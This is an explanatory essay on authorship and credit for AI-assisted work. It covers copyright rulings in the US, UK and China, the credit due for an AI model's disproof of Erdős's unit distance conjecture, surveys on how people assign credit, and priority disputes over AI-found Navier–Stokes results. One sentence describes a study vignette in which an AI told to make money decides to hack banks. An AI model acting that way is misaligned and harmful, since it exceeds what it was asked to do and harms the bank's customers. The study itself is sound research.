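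Thaler had tried something similar with patents, and lost in 2022 when another appeal court held that only a human can be an inventor. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or software. A person who uses one is the inventor if she conceived the invention, meaning she formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing in her own mind. The guidance withdrew a 2024 version that had judged a user's contribution by rules meant for joint inventors. The new version seems simpler, but someone who only recognises that a model's answer is good may have trouble showing that she conceived it.

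### Why a prompt is not enough

The Copyright Office's January 2025 report addresses the question that Thaler's case left open. Its test is whether a human determined the expressive elements of a work, such as the wording of a sentence or the pose of a figure. It concludes that prompts alone don't give a user enough control for that, at least with the systems then available.

Courts had already ruled on when one person's instructions make her the author of what another person produces, and the U.S. Copyright Office drew on several of these cases. In one, a charity commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions, which the court held were only ideas. In another, a woman told programmers what a piece of software should do, and she wasn't its author either. But a man who had a printer combine and rescale a set of maps was the author of the result, because his instructions were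 so exact that the printer only had to carry them out.

Someone who types a prompt is usually more like the charity than the man with the maps. One of the report's examples is a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring, size or pose, so the system supplied them, and it also gave the cat a human hand that wasn't in the prompt.

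A longer prompt would leave fewer gaps, and some commenters thought that a long enough one should make the user an author. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that it would if the output reflected the user's own original conception. The Authors Guild allowed for this only in rare cases, because the process is so unpredictable. The Kernochan Center at Columbia Law School pointed out that one prompt can produce any number of pictures, and warned that giving the user copyright in all of them would come close to giving her copyright in a method, which the law forbids.

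Revising the prompt doesn't strengthen the user's claim to authorship either. Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) quotes the Office comparing it to "re-rolling" the dice. The user gets more results to choose from but no more control over how the system makes each one. When she accepts a picture, she is approving the system's interpretation of her request.

This may seem harsh towards someone who spends weeks on a picture, but the Supreme Court had already held in *Feist* that effort doesn't earn a copyright. And if a user wouldn't be the author of a picture that came up on her first try, it would be odd if she became its author by rejecting 500 others before it.

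Several commenters pointed out that photographers also rely on luck. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office replied that some randomness doesn't rule out authorship, because authorship depends on the degree of human control rather than on whether the result was predictable. A result can also be predictable without the user controlling it. Midjourney users can fix a number called the seed, which makes the same prompt return nearly the same picture each time, but they still haven't decided what the picture looks like.

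The Office's conclusion about prompts is likely to become outdated sooner than the rest of the report, because it depends on how the systems worked in January 2025. Newer systems can change one detail of a picture on request without changing the rest. A user who gives fifty such instructions has decided much more about the final picture than one who types fifty prompts and gets a new picture each time. The Office said it would keep its conclusions under review.

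### Three ways to keep protection

People can use AI and still own much of what they make. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) summarises three ways to do so.

The user can start with work of her own that remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a face surrounded by flowers, gave the drawing to an image generator, and registered the result as "Rose Enigma". The registration covers the parts of the drawing that are still visible, but not the shading and depth that the system added. The same applies to a story that a user writes and then has a model polish, to the extent that her sentences survive.

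She can also select and arrange what the system produces, as the editor of an anthology does with other people's poems. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* is the usual example. Kashtanova wrote the text and made the pictures in Midjourney by trial and error, using hundreds or thousands of prompts. The Copyright Office registered the whole book before it learned that Kashtanova had used Midjourney. In February 2023 it replaced that registration with a narrower one, which covers the text and how Kashtanova selected the pictures and arranged them with the text. Anyone may copy a single picture from the book, but reprinting whole pages would probably infringe the copyright.

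Mondaq's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs* notes that choosing one picture out of several doesn't count as this kind of selection. A person has to select more than one thing and put them together.

Finally, she can modify the output. If she repaints a figure or rewrites a paragraph creatively enough, she owns the changes, but correcting the spelling wouldn't qualify.

Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-generation company Invoke, obtained a copyright registration for "A Single Piece of American Cheese" without drawing any of it. He generated a picture, then marked small areas for the system to redraw one at a time, a technique called inpainting. He did this about 35 times. The Office at first refused to register the picture, but changed its mind in January 2025 after he supplied a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated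 material.

Keirsey therefore owns the arrangement of the pieces in his picture, though nobody owns the pieces themselves. His right is narrow, but it is enough to stop someone from selling prints of the whole picture. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and a year later it reported thousands of registrations for works made using AI.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

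Allen wants more than this. He wrote at least 624 prompts to get the image he called "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", then retouched and enlarged it, using Photoshop for the retouching. The Office would consider registering his retouching if he disclaimed the image Midjourney made. He refused, and in September 2024 sued in federal court in Colorado.

IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) sets out the arguments in the motion Allen filed in August 2025. He says that copyright requires only a spark of creativity and that his image obviously has one, since it won a state art competition. He also compares Midjourney to a camera. The Supreme Court held in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884) that the photographer Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde even though a machine had recorded it. Allen says that he likewise had a picture in mind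 and kept working until he got it, and that the Office should not police an artist's methods.

In its reply of 16 January 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted the comparison with Sarony but said it worked against Allen. Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. Allen said his prompts covered such things as the subject, tone, colours, composition and period style. He wouldn't disclose the prompts because he thought that would be like explaining a magic trick, so nobody could check how much of the image they specified.

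The Office used other people's prompts to show how loosely Midjourney followed them. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four different rabbits, several with high ears and at least one that looked unhappy. The prompt "Celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve different pitchers. In its own documentation, Midjourney warned that a prompt for a party with no cake would probably produce an image with a cake.

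Allen also argues that artists may adopt happy accidents as their own. He relies on a 1951 decision in which a court remarked that an engraver could claim a variation caused by bad eyesight or a clap of thunder. The Office replied that the engraver's slip is the engraver's work, while Allen is trying to adopt something that Midjourney made. That seems right, and Allen himself concedes that picking up a shell on a beach may not make it yours.

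The Office's account of Allen's process is less convincing. The Office says that he could only accept or reject each complete image, and that nothing suggests his first 623 prompts influenced the last one. But it also says that he used Midjourney's "variations" feature, which takes a chosen image and makes four more with a similar style and composition. Some of his choices therefore carried over into later images. He still had much less control than Keirsey, who could change one part of a picture and keep the rest.

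The comparison with photography also raises a problem for the Office. Most people who take a holiday snapshot don't arrange the light or choose anybody's costume, yet hardly anyone doubts that they own the photograph. A commenter on IPWatchdog's article thought that a strict test of human creativity would strip copyright from most amateur photography. The Office answers that a photographer owns only what she contributed, such as the framing, and not the church or the blue sky behind it. A person who types a prompt doesn't frame anything in that sense, though she may well have thought harder about her picture than the tourist did.

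Law360's page on *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists no ruling, and its latest entry is from 20 January 2026. Both sides have asked Judge William Martínez to decide the case without a trial. He may not need to decide whether prompting can ever amount to authorship. The Copyright Office refused registration because Allen wouldn't disclaim the Midjourney image, and a court reviewing an agency's decision usually asks only whether the agency applied the law properly and had enough evidence. Allen could lose because of the facts of his own case, which would leave the question open for someone who kept better records and used a newer system.

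### The British rule

The United Kingdom has protected works without a human author since 1988. Under section 9(3) of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, compared with the author's life plus 70 years for an ordinary book.

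The Act doesn't say whether the user or the company that built the system makes the arrangements. In the main case, *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), the High Court had to decide who authored the pictures shown on screen while someone played a pool video game. It chose the person who had designed the game and written the program. The player had contributed nothing artistic. Someone who prompts an image generator contributes more than a player does, so they probably have a better claim than the company, but no court has settled the point.

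The rule also fits badly with the requirement that a work be original. British courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, but a computer-generated work by definition has no human author. Lawyers have argued for years over whether any such work could pass that test.

In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government doubted that many people were using the protection. Its March 2026 report on copyright and AI proposed removing it, while keeping ordinary copyright for works that people create with AI's help. Parliament would have to change the Act, which would bring British law close to the American position.

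For more than 35 years, Britain offered the protection that American critics want, and nobody has shown that it led to much extra investment. This is weak evidence about incentives, because the rule had little to encourage. For most of that time, computers couldn't write a readable story or paint a convincing picture.

### Chinese rulings for and against users

Chinese courts also require a human author, but some have accepted the person who wrote the prompts as the author. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man named Li, who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman. A blogger had removed Li's watermark and used the portrait to illustrate a poem without permission. The court found that Li had chosen the prompts and their order, set the technical parameters, and kept adjusting both until he got what he wanted. It held that the picture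 reflected his choices and taste, and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70.

Li's method was similar to Allen's. The Beijing court counted repeated adjustment as evidence of authorship, whereas the US Copyright Office considers it evidence that the user lacked control. The court also said that protecting such pictures would encourage people to create with new tools, the incentive argument that the Office rejected.

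A court in Changshu, in Jiangsu province, took a similar approach in 2025. It protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon on a river, which had been made with Midjourney and edited by its maker in Photoshop. The defendants had built a real balloon installation that resembled the picture, but the court allowed this because they had taken only the idea.

Other claimants have lost. A designer named Feng used Midjourney to make pictures of transparent, butterfly-shaped chairs for children, then sued a company that sold similar chairs. The court in Zhangjiagang, also in Jiangsu, rejected his claim in 2025. He couldn't reproduce the pictures or provide records of how he had made them, and the court thought his prompts were too simple to show any individual choices. An appeal court upheld the decision. The Beijing Internet Court, which had ruled for Li, later rejected a claim over a picture of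 a cat pendant because the claimant had only a later reconstruction of how it was made.

These decisions conflict less than they may seem to. Li could show the court what he had typed and how the picture changed, but the people who lost could not. Chinese courts generally don't have to follow each other's rulings, though, so even a user with good records can't be sure of winning. Anyone who expects a lawsuit can also exploit this approach by padding her records with adjustments that made little difference.

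### One illustrated story under three laws

Suppose a user asks a model for a children's story about a lighthouse keeper's dog, and the model writes 3,000 words. She rewrites about a third of them. She then prompts an image generator for 20 pictures, revising each prompt a few times, and lays them out with the text. She publishes the book under her own name, and a rival copies from it.

| What the rival copies | United States | United Kingdom | China |
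|---|---|---|---|
| One of the pictures | No claim | Probably a claim, for 50 years | A claim if her records show real choices |
| Sentences the model wrote and she left alone | No claim | Probably a claim, for 50 years | A claim if her records show real choices |
| Passages she rewrote creatively | A claim | A claim | A claim |
| The whole book, in her arrangement | A claim to her rewriting and arrangement | A claim | A claim, at least to her rewriting and arrangement |
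| The general idea of the story | No claim | No claim | No claim |

Her position in the United States is much like Kashtanova's, except that she owns only part of the text. Before she can sue, she has to apply for registration and disclaim, in a sentence or two, what the models made. The rival can lawfully print her pictures of the dog on merchandise.

Her British claim to the pictures depends on a court deciding that she made the necessary arrangements and that the pictures are original. She would lose that claim if Parliament removed the protection, but she would keep her claim to the passages she rewrote and probably to the layout.

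In China she would need to show the court her prompts, her settings and the pictures she rejected. If she had typed one short prompt for each picture and accepted the first result, she would probably lose her claim to the pictures, as Feng did. Her drafts would also help in the other two countries, since she may have to prove which sentences she rewrote.

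## Whether combining known ideas still earns credit when a machine does it

Copyright doesn't protect the act of combining two ideas, but scholars have long given credit for it. Perelman, for example, got credit for using work by Cheeger and Aleksandrov that hardly anyone had connected with the Poincaré conjecture. Nobody asked whether he had seen the connection suddenly or after years of failed attempts.

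Some people think a model that finds such a connection has done the same thing, so the discovery deserves the same recognition, whoever receives it. Others think human combiners earn praise because seeing what everyone else missed takes insight. They argue that a model trained on most of the literature can find a connection by trying one combination after another, which takes only patience, so more of the credit should go to the people who supplied the ideas. Both sides can accept that the combination was new and the proof correct. They disagree about whether how a connection was found affects how much credit it earns, and whether any credit withheld from the finder passes to the sources.

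OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a good test case, because nine mathematicians identified which of its ideas were already known and recorded their opinions of the proof.

### What the unit distance proof combined

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the grid. A point in the middle of a large grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because $5^2$ equals $3^2+4^2$ as well as $5^2+0^2$. Shrink the grid until the distance 5 becomes 1, and it has about $6n$ pairs. Larger grids contain distances that occur in even more directions, and they give about

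$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $c$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the number of pairs rises only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. OpenAI's model proved him wrong by constructing arrangements, for infinitely many values of $n$, with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. Nobody knows the true maximum, though it can't grow faster than $n^{4/3}$.

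The proof extends an algebraic description of Erdős's grid. One can treat the point $(3,4)$ as the complex number $3+4i$, and all the grid points together as a number system called the Gaussian integers. In this system the prime 5 splits into two mirror-image factors, $2+i$ and $2-i$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{2+i}{2-i}=\frac{3+4i}{5},$$

which lies exactly one unit from zero. So a prime that splits this way supplies unit steps in new directions. Erdős got more directions by using more primes. One can also keep the primes and move to a larger number system, called a number field, whose degree measures how much larger it is than the ordinary fractions. In a field of high degree, a single prime can split into many mirror-image pairs, and the different ways of choosing from those pairs give a huge number of unit steps.

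Alon and colleagues trace the machinery behind this to three groups of mathematicians:

- **Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh.** The factors of a prime in a number field may not be actual numbers. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had sorted combinations of such factors into classes and used the fact that dividing two members of the same class does give a number. If there are far more combinations than classes, some class has many members, which yields many unit steps.
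- **Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich.** They showed that one can build fields of ever higher degree while a measure of complexity, the root discriminant, stays below a fixed limit. This stops the number of classes from growing too fast.
- **Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna.** They built such fields so that infinitely many primes keep splitting completely. The model needed only a weaker version of their argument.

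The model's new step was to let the degree grow. For a field of degree $2f$, the proof gives at most $b^f$ points and at least about $a^f$ unit pairs, where $a$ and $b$ stay fixed and $a$ is larger. To use much simpler numbers than the real ones, if $b$ were 100 and $a$ were 200, there would be at least $n^{1.15}$ pairs however large $f$ became, so the advantage over Erdős's grid would persist. The points start in a space of $2f$ dimensions, but the unit steps have length 1 in every coordinate, so they are still unit steps when the points are projected onto a plane.

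Mathematicians had reasons to miss this. Almost everyone believed the conjecture, so few people tried to disprove it. The obvious generalisation also leads nowhere. Sawin explained that if one picks a field and takes more and more points from it, every field gives Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that a larger field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of raising the degree, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. (Hendrik Lenstra and others had used growing fields to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings, but those subjects involve high-dimensional spaces from the start.)

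The model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and the nine mathematicians then simplified it. The model's proof used many primes and had to control how all of them split while keeping the root discriminant small. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that high powers of one prime are enough. The simplified proof takes a few pages and gives an explicit $\delta$ of about $6\times10^{-38}$, which Sawin raised to 0.014 in separate work. The nine also supplied much of the history that the model's paper had left out.

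### Insight or patience

Alon and colleagues judged the proof separately and emphasised different things. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, credited the model with "original ingenious ideas". He had read its reasoning, most of which was a search for a counterexample. The model ran through a vast range of ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, was a little less surprised once he saw that the counterexample extended Erdős's own construction. He said a human would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to try to disprove the conjecture, have enough faith in other number fields to persist with them, and know the relevant number theory. The model met all of these conditions. Bloom attributed successes like this to "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with many techniques.

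Melanie Matchett Wood believed that experts like the nine would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier and they had spent as long looking for one as they later spent on the model's proof. But she said nobody had any particular reason to bring them together. Tsimerman warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once somebody has finished it.

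Gowers suggested a measure of difficulty that helps here. He imagined giving an expert the shortest set of hints from which she could reconstruct a proof. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down, she could do without them by trying all $2^k$ possibilities, so he put the difficulty at roughly

$$2^k+t,$$

where $t$ is the time she needs to rebuild the proof from the right hints. Ten bits of hints mean 1,024 possibilities, and thirty bits mean more than a billion. For the unit distance proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree. Gowers guessed that these are fairly short in total, and shorter than the hints for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture of Erdős's.

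On this measure, someone can find a proof through insight, which lets them skip most of the search, or through the patience to carry it out. Either can lead to a proof with short hints, so the finished proof doesn't show which one its finder used. A mathematician who filled notebooks with a thousand failed ideas before one worked would still get full credit for the theorem, so it would be odd to dismiss a model's proof because the model searched for it.

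vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, makes a stronger charge, that the model was probably lucky. On this account, it joins fragments of its training data in the same way whether it is inventing a false fact or finding a proof, and only the nine mathematicians could tell which it had done. A human combiner also judges which of her ideas to trust. The essay reasonably asks how many wrong proofs OpenAI's models had produced for each right one.

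Luck is a poor explanation for repeated success, however. OpenAI later tested how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computing. In August it published ten more results, and the model that found them also wrote the proofs in Lean. Because Lean can check those proofs, the system doesn't need nine mathematicians to pick out the correct ones.

### Which grounds for credit a machine can meet

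Credit is easiest to justify by the novelty of the connection, since nobody had used growing fields on this problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a stricter test. An AI system would earn substantive credit if it supplied the essential idea, the decisive proof and the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. The unit distance model supplied the idea and the proof, but people did much of the interpreting. Wood's remarks suggest that nobody else was about to make the discovery.

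The result was also difficult by ordinary standards. Alon thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Gowers, despite his guess about the hints, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation if a human had submitted it.

Credit for a discovery has never required effort, so a model's lack of effort in the human sense is no reason to withhold it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls Jean-Pierre Serre saying that his revolutionary paper on coherent sheaves took no thinking, as if his typewriter had written it. Nobody has suggested that Serre deserves less credit for the paper because of this.

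Credit is harder to justify if it depends on understanding. Bessis, a former research mathematician, argues that theorems were only ever a proxy for understanding. Humans could rarely solve a big conjecture without developing new concepts, so rewarding the theorem usually meant rewarding the concepts too. A model may be able to prove the theorem without them. In remarks to New Scientist quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, Terence Tao makes the related complaint that a model may spend pages on something obvious and then compress the hardest part into a few sentences.

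If the aim is understanding, the people who make a machine's proof readable deserve much of the credit. The unit distance proof does more for understanding than most machine proofs. Shankar thought the model had written it up quite well, and Bloom said mathematicians had learned from it that number theory is more relevant to such problems than they had suspected, though it gave them no powerful new geometric tools.

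The solution contained a technique that has proved widely useful to others. Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, used fields of high degree to disprove another well-known conjecture. It held that for any finite set of numbers, either the collection of all sums of pairs or the collection of all products of pairs, or both, must be nearly as large as possible. In June, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) and *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026) followed with work on related problems. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* notes that mathematicians prize solutions to open problems partly because a good one may contain a technique that others can use widely.

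### Whether the credit passes to the sources

Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna contributed the same fields whether Sawin, Tsimerman or a model thought of using them. Even if the model showed no insight, that wouldn't be a reason to give the three mathematicians more credit.

Gowers's measure provides a better argument for giving the sources more credit. The hints are short largely because so much of the proof was already in print, and it takes few words to tell someone to look it up. But this would be equally true if a human had found the connection, so the credit the sources deserve depends on how much of the proof they supplied, not on who or what combined it.

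Victor Wang, another of the nine, asked whether Hajir and his co-authors had imagined, when they wrote their papers, that an AI might use them for headline results with large financial consequences. One could share his concern about who profits from the connection and still think the connection was brilliant.

### Whether cheapness lowers credit

Each of Astra's August results cost about $200 in generated text. If anyone can buy a connection between two theorems for that price, it seems strange to honour someone for finding one as we would honour Perelman.

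*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) argues that credit should depend on whether a contribution could be replaced, rather than on how much work it took. By that standard, a connection that any capable model could find would earn little credit. The paper describes a physicist supervising an AI agent that wrote scientific software. The agent did most of the work, but the physicist intervened decisively three times, in ways that no agent in the study could have.

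But irreplaceability may last only months. In May, the unit distance disproof required an internal model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. In July, *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reported that an agent using a publicly available model had disproved the conjecture that Bloom and his colleagues disproved in May. Because their disproof was already public, the later disproofs are better evidence that such work is getting easier than evidence of originality.

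An inexpensive proof can also be a good one. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. The model took a different approach from the usual one and proved the result in less than a page. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the proof to those in "The Book", where Erdős imagined God kept the most elegant proofs.

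Bessis thinks a great many connections between existing problems and concepts remain unnoticed, and he calls this stock the "Overhang". One mathematician states a problem, another develops a concept, and a third is rewarded for noticing that the concept solves the problem. A typical mathematician reads a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions, so models are in a much better position to find these connections.

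Anyone who dismisses joining a known concept to a known problem as lookup when a model does it can't consistently call it genius when a person does the same thing with the same materials. Bessis accepts that this applies to his own career. He made his name by solving a classical conjecture, but considers himself a "social parasite" on his earlier self, who had written the definitions that made the solution possible.

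The answer depends on what credit means. Under the priority rule, credit for a discovery doesn't depend on how long the result took, but admiration for someone's ability does depend on how hard the work was at the time. Windows on Theory mentions that sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians earned jobs through equation-solving duels. Software now solves those equations instantly, so nobody would get a job that way today, but the people who first found the formulas are no less admirable.

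If a model could easily have found a connection between known ideas, that is a reason to be less impressed when someone makes it today, and the same standard has to apply to people and machines. It is no reason to think less of a similar connection that someone made in 1990. The standard is hard on a mathematician who finds a connection without AI, since her colleagues can't tell that she worked unaided.

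The sources have a stronger claim to credit under the argument from incentives than under the argument about insight. Even if connections become easy to make, mathematicians will still need people to develop the ideas worth connecting, at least until machines do that well too. That is a reason to shift prizes and jobs towards developing concepts, including when a human makes the final connection.

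### How people assign credit in experiments

Several experiments have examined whether people apply the same standard to humans and machines. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company who had used generative AI. Each imagined writing a document at work with a partner, either an AI system (77 participants) or a colleague (78). They rated who should get authorship on a scale from −3 (the participant alone) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner alone).

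| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner | Statistically significant gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Elaborated on ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 | Yes |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Wrote an equal share of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Synthesised the participant's notes and ideas | −0.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Wrote all the text | 2.05 | 2.70 | Yes |

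The AI got clearly less credit than a human for writing the same amount of text, but the gap was small and uncertain for new ideas and synthesis, the contributions most like recombination. This is mildly encouraging for people who want one standard for humans and machines, but it isn't strong evidence. A survey of this size could easily miss a modest gap, and the partner was synthesising the participant's own notes rather than strangers' theorems.

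Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, come closer to the question of sources. Their four-country experiment, run in 2023, concerned Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had written it by hand, used a standard model, or used a model personalised with Robin's own earlier writing. About half the participants read that the post was useful, and rated from 0 to 100 how much credit Robin deserved. (The others judged a harmful post, to test the credit–blame asymmetry.)

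| Country | Participants | Standard model compared with no AI | Personalised model compared with standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | 18.5 points less | 14.3 points more |
| United States | 463 | 24.7 points less | 17.6 points more |
| China | 603 | 11.8 points less | 5.1 points more (not significant) |
| Singapore | 288 | No usable data | 17.6 points more |

In the three countries with full data, Robin got about as much credit with the personalised model as without AI. Robin did the same amount of work on the post with the personalised model as with the standard one, so that can't explain why Robin got more credit with the personalised model. The two models differed in whose earlier writing they had learned from. One participant approved of the personalised output because it was "not statistically derived from the masses".

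People who withhold credit from the user don't necessarily give it to the many people whose work the system learned from. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments based on *Edmond de Belamy*, an AI-generated portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk divided responsibility and money among the artist who trained the algorithm, the curator who chose the picture, the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and the "crowd" whose work supplied the training images. They gave the most to the artist and the least to the crowd. The reported statistics imply about 130 participants in the first experiment and 320 in the second.

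In the second experiment, some participants read about an AI tool and others about an AI artist with humanlike qualities. Those who read the humanlike description assigned more responsibility and money to the technologist and less to the human artist, but the amount they gave the crowd did not differ significantly. So when a company announces that its model has made a discovery, the wording may lead readers to credit the company more and the user less, without giving more credit to the people whose earlier work the model used.

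*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) suggests that people sometimes judge an agent by its role rather than by whether it is a human or an AI. Participants read a story in which a human tells an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack banks, or a version with the roles swapped. They put more blame on whichever did the hacking. The study didn't test credit for a proof, and people might be less even-handed about that.

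A rule that gave less credit for combinations made by machines would also be hard to apply. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared research proposals from human–AI teams with proposals from all-human teams. Human evaluators rated the two about equally, and it was only partly possible to tell which kind of team had written a proposal.

Surveys like these can predict how the public will react to a rule or a press release, but they are less reliable at predicting what people will do. *Does AI-assisted labor change how earnings are spent?* found that the amount of help participants got from an AI explained 46% of the variation in whether they felt they had earned their pay, but had no detectable effect on how they spent it. Similarly, an employer might say that a machine-assisted theorem deserves less credit and still hire the person who published it.

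A survey also cannot settle who deserves credit, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. The crowd may have ranked last only because people find it hard to imagine thousands of unnamed contributors. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) similarly argues that a detailed record of who did what can show that an AI influenced a decision, but that whether this should reduce someone's professional credit depends on the norms of her field. A survey of mathematicians would therefore be more informative about discovery credit in mathematics than a survey of the general public, because mathematicians decide what their customs reward.

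## Who was first when many people can ask the same model

Mathematicians settle most questions of priority by date, but they usually also give credit to someone who came a close second. For example, they credit both Gorbachev and Cohn and Elkies with the same method for sphere packing, because the two sides found it independently. This works when important results are rare and take a long time to reach, because someone who published a similar proof within weeks of a rival had almost certainly started long before hearing about the rival's.

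With a capable model and enough computing power, a group can start after hearing that a rival has succeeded and still finish before the rival publishes. The dates then don't show who worked independently. And if many people can get a result by asking the same model, the first person to get it may only have asked earliest.

A rumour that somebody has solved a problem can help others solve it. They learn that present methods are enough, and if they also hear how the solver approached it, they may save much more searching. On Gowers's measure of difficulty, each correct bit of information halves the search for a proof. A company that can try every approach at once gains less from knowing the right one, but the rumour still gives it a reason to spend money on the problem.

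### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u-\nu\Delta u+\nabla p=f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity, and $f$ an outside force such as a propeller. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem statement lists four versions to prove. In A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth, while in C and D, a smooth force can make a flow blow up. The Euler equations are the same except that $\nu$ is zero, and researchers often treat them as a step towards Navier–Stokes.

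Two groups using AI divided the main results between them in 2026.

| | With a smooth outside force | With no outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Alpöge and Buckmaster: found 15 August, released 7 September | OpenAI: announced 8 September. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu: 20 November |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI: found 5 September, released 8 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster: 20 November |

A force of zero counts as smooth, so a blowup with no force settles the forced version too.

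### From the first idea to the rumour

Both groups had predecessors in Spain. Most people looking for a blowup used computer simulations, but in his 2021 doctoral thesis Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needed no computer. By 2023 he and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, had shown that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a rough force, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

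Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the strategy. Write $N(u)$ for the left-hand side of the equation of motion. One starts with a gently varying flow $u_{lo}$ that needs a force $f_{lo}$, and adds a small, rapidly varying correction $u_{hi}$:

$$N(u_{lo}+u_{hi})=f_{lo}+f_{hi}$$

If the correction makes the flow much steeper with very little extra force, one can repeat the step with finer and finer corrections, and the flow blows up in the limit. But infinitely many small, smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Córdoba (2025) and two co-authors still needed a rough force for the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid of uneven density.

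Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent about a year trying to make the force smooth. They describe this as a personal project without their employers' involvement. Using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they had blowup results for both the Boussinesq and the Euler equations on 15 August 2026. Lean verified the work on 22 August. They didn't publish it then because they thought the model's first write-up was the worst in the history of mathematics and wanted to make it readable.

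On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and it set the model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems. Nearly 100 agents, which were copies of the model working together, solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then concentrated on Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents working together had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and verifying it in Lean took another 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

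Buckmaster had meanwhile heard a rumour that seemed to be about him. On 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to say that he and Alpöge had a result and would post the paper and the Lean version together. The mathematician replied that details would help avoid competition, and offered free computing.

### The calls of 6 September

OpenAI contacted the pair once Lean had accepted its proof. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck said that a model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input" and promised that "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." The promise is more reasonable than it sounds, because Bubeck thought at the time that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. He didn't learn that they had instead solved forced Euler until he spoke to Buckmaster.

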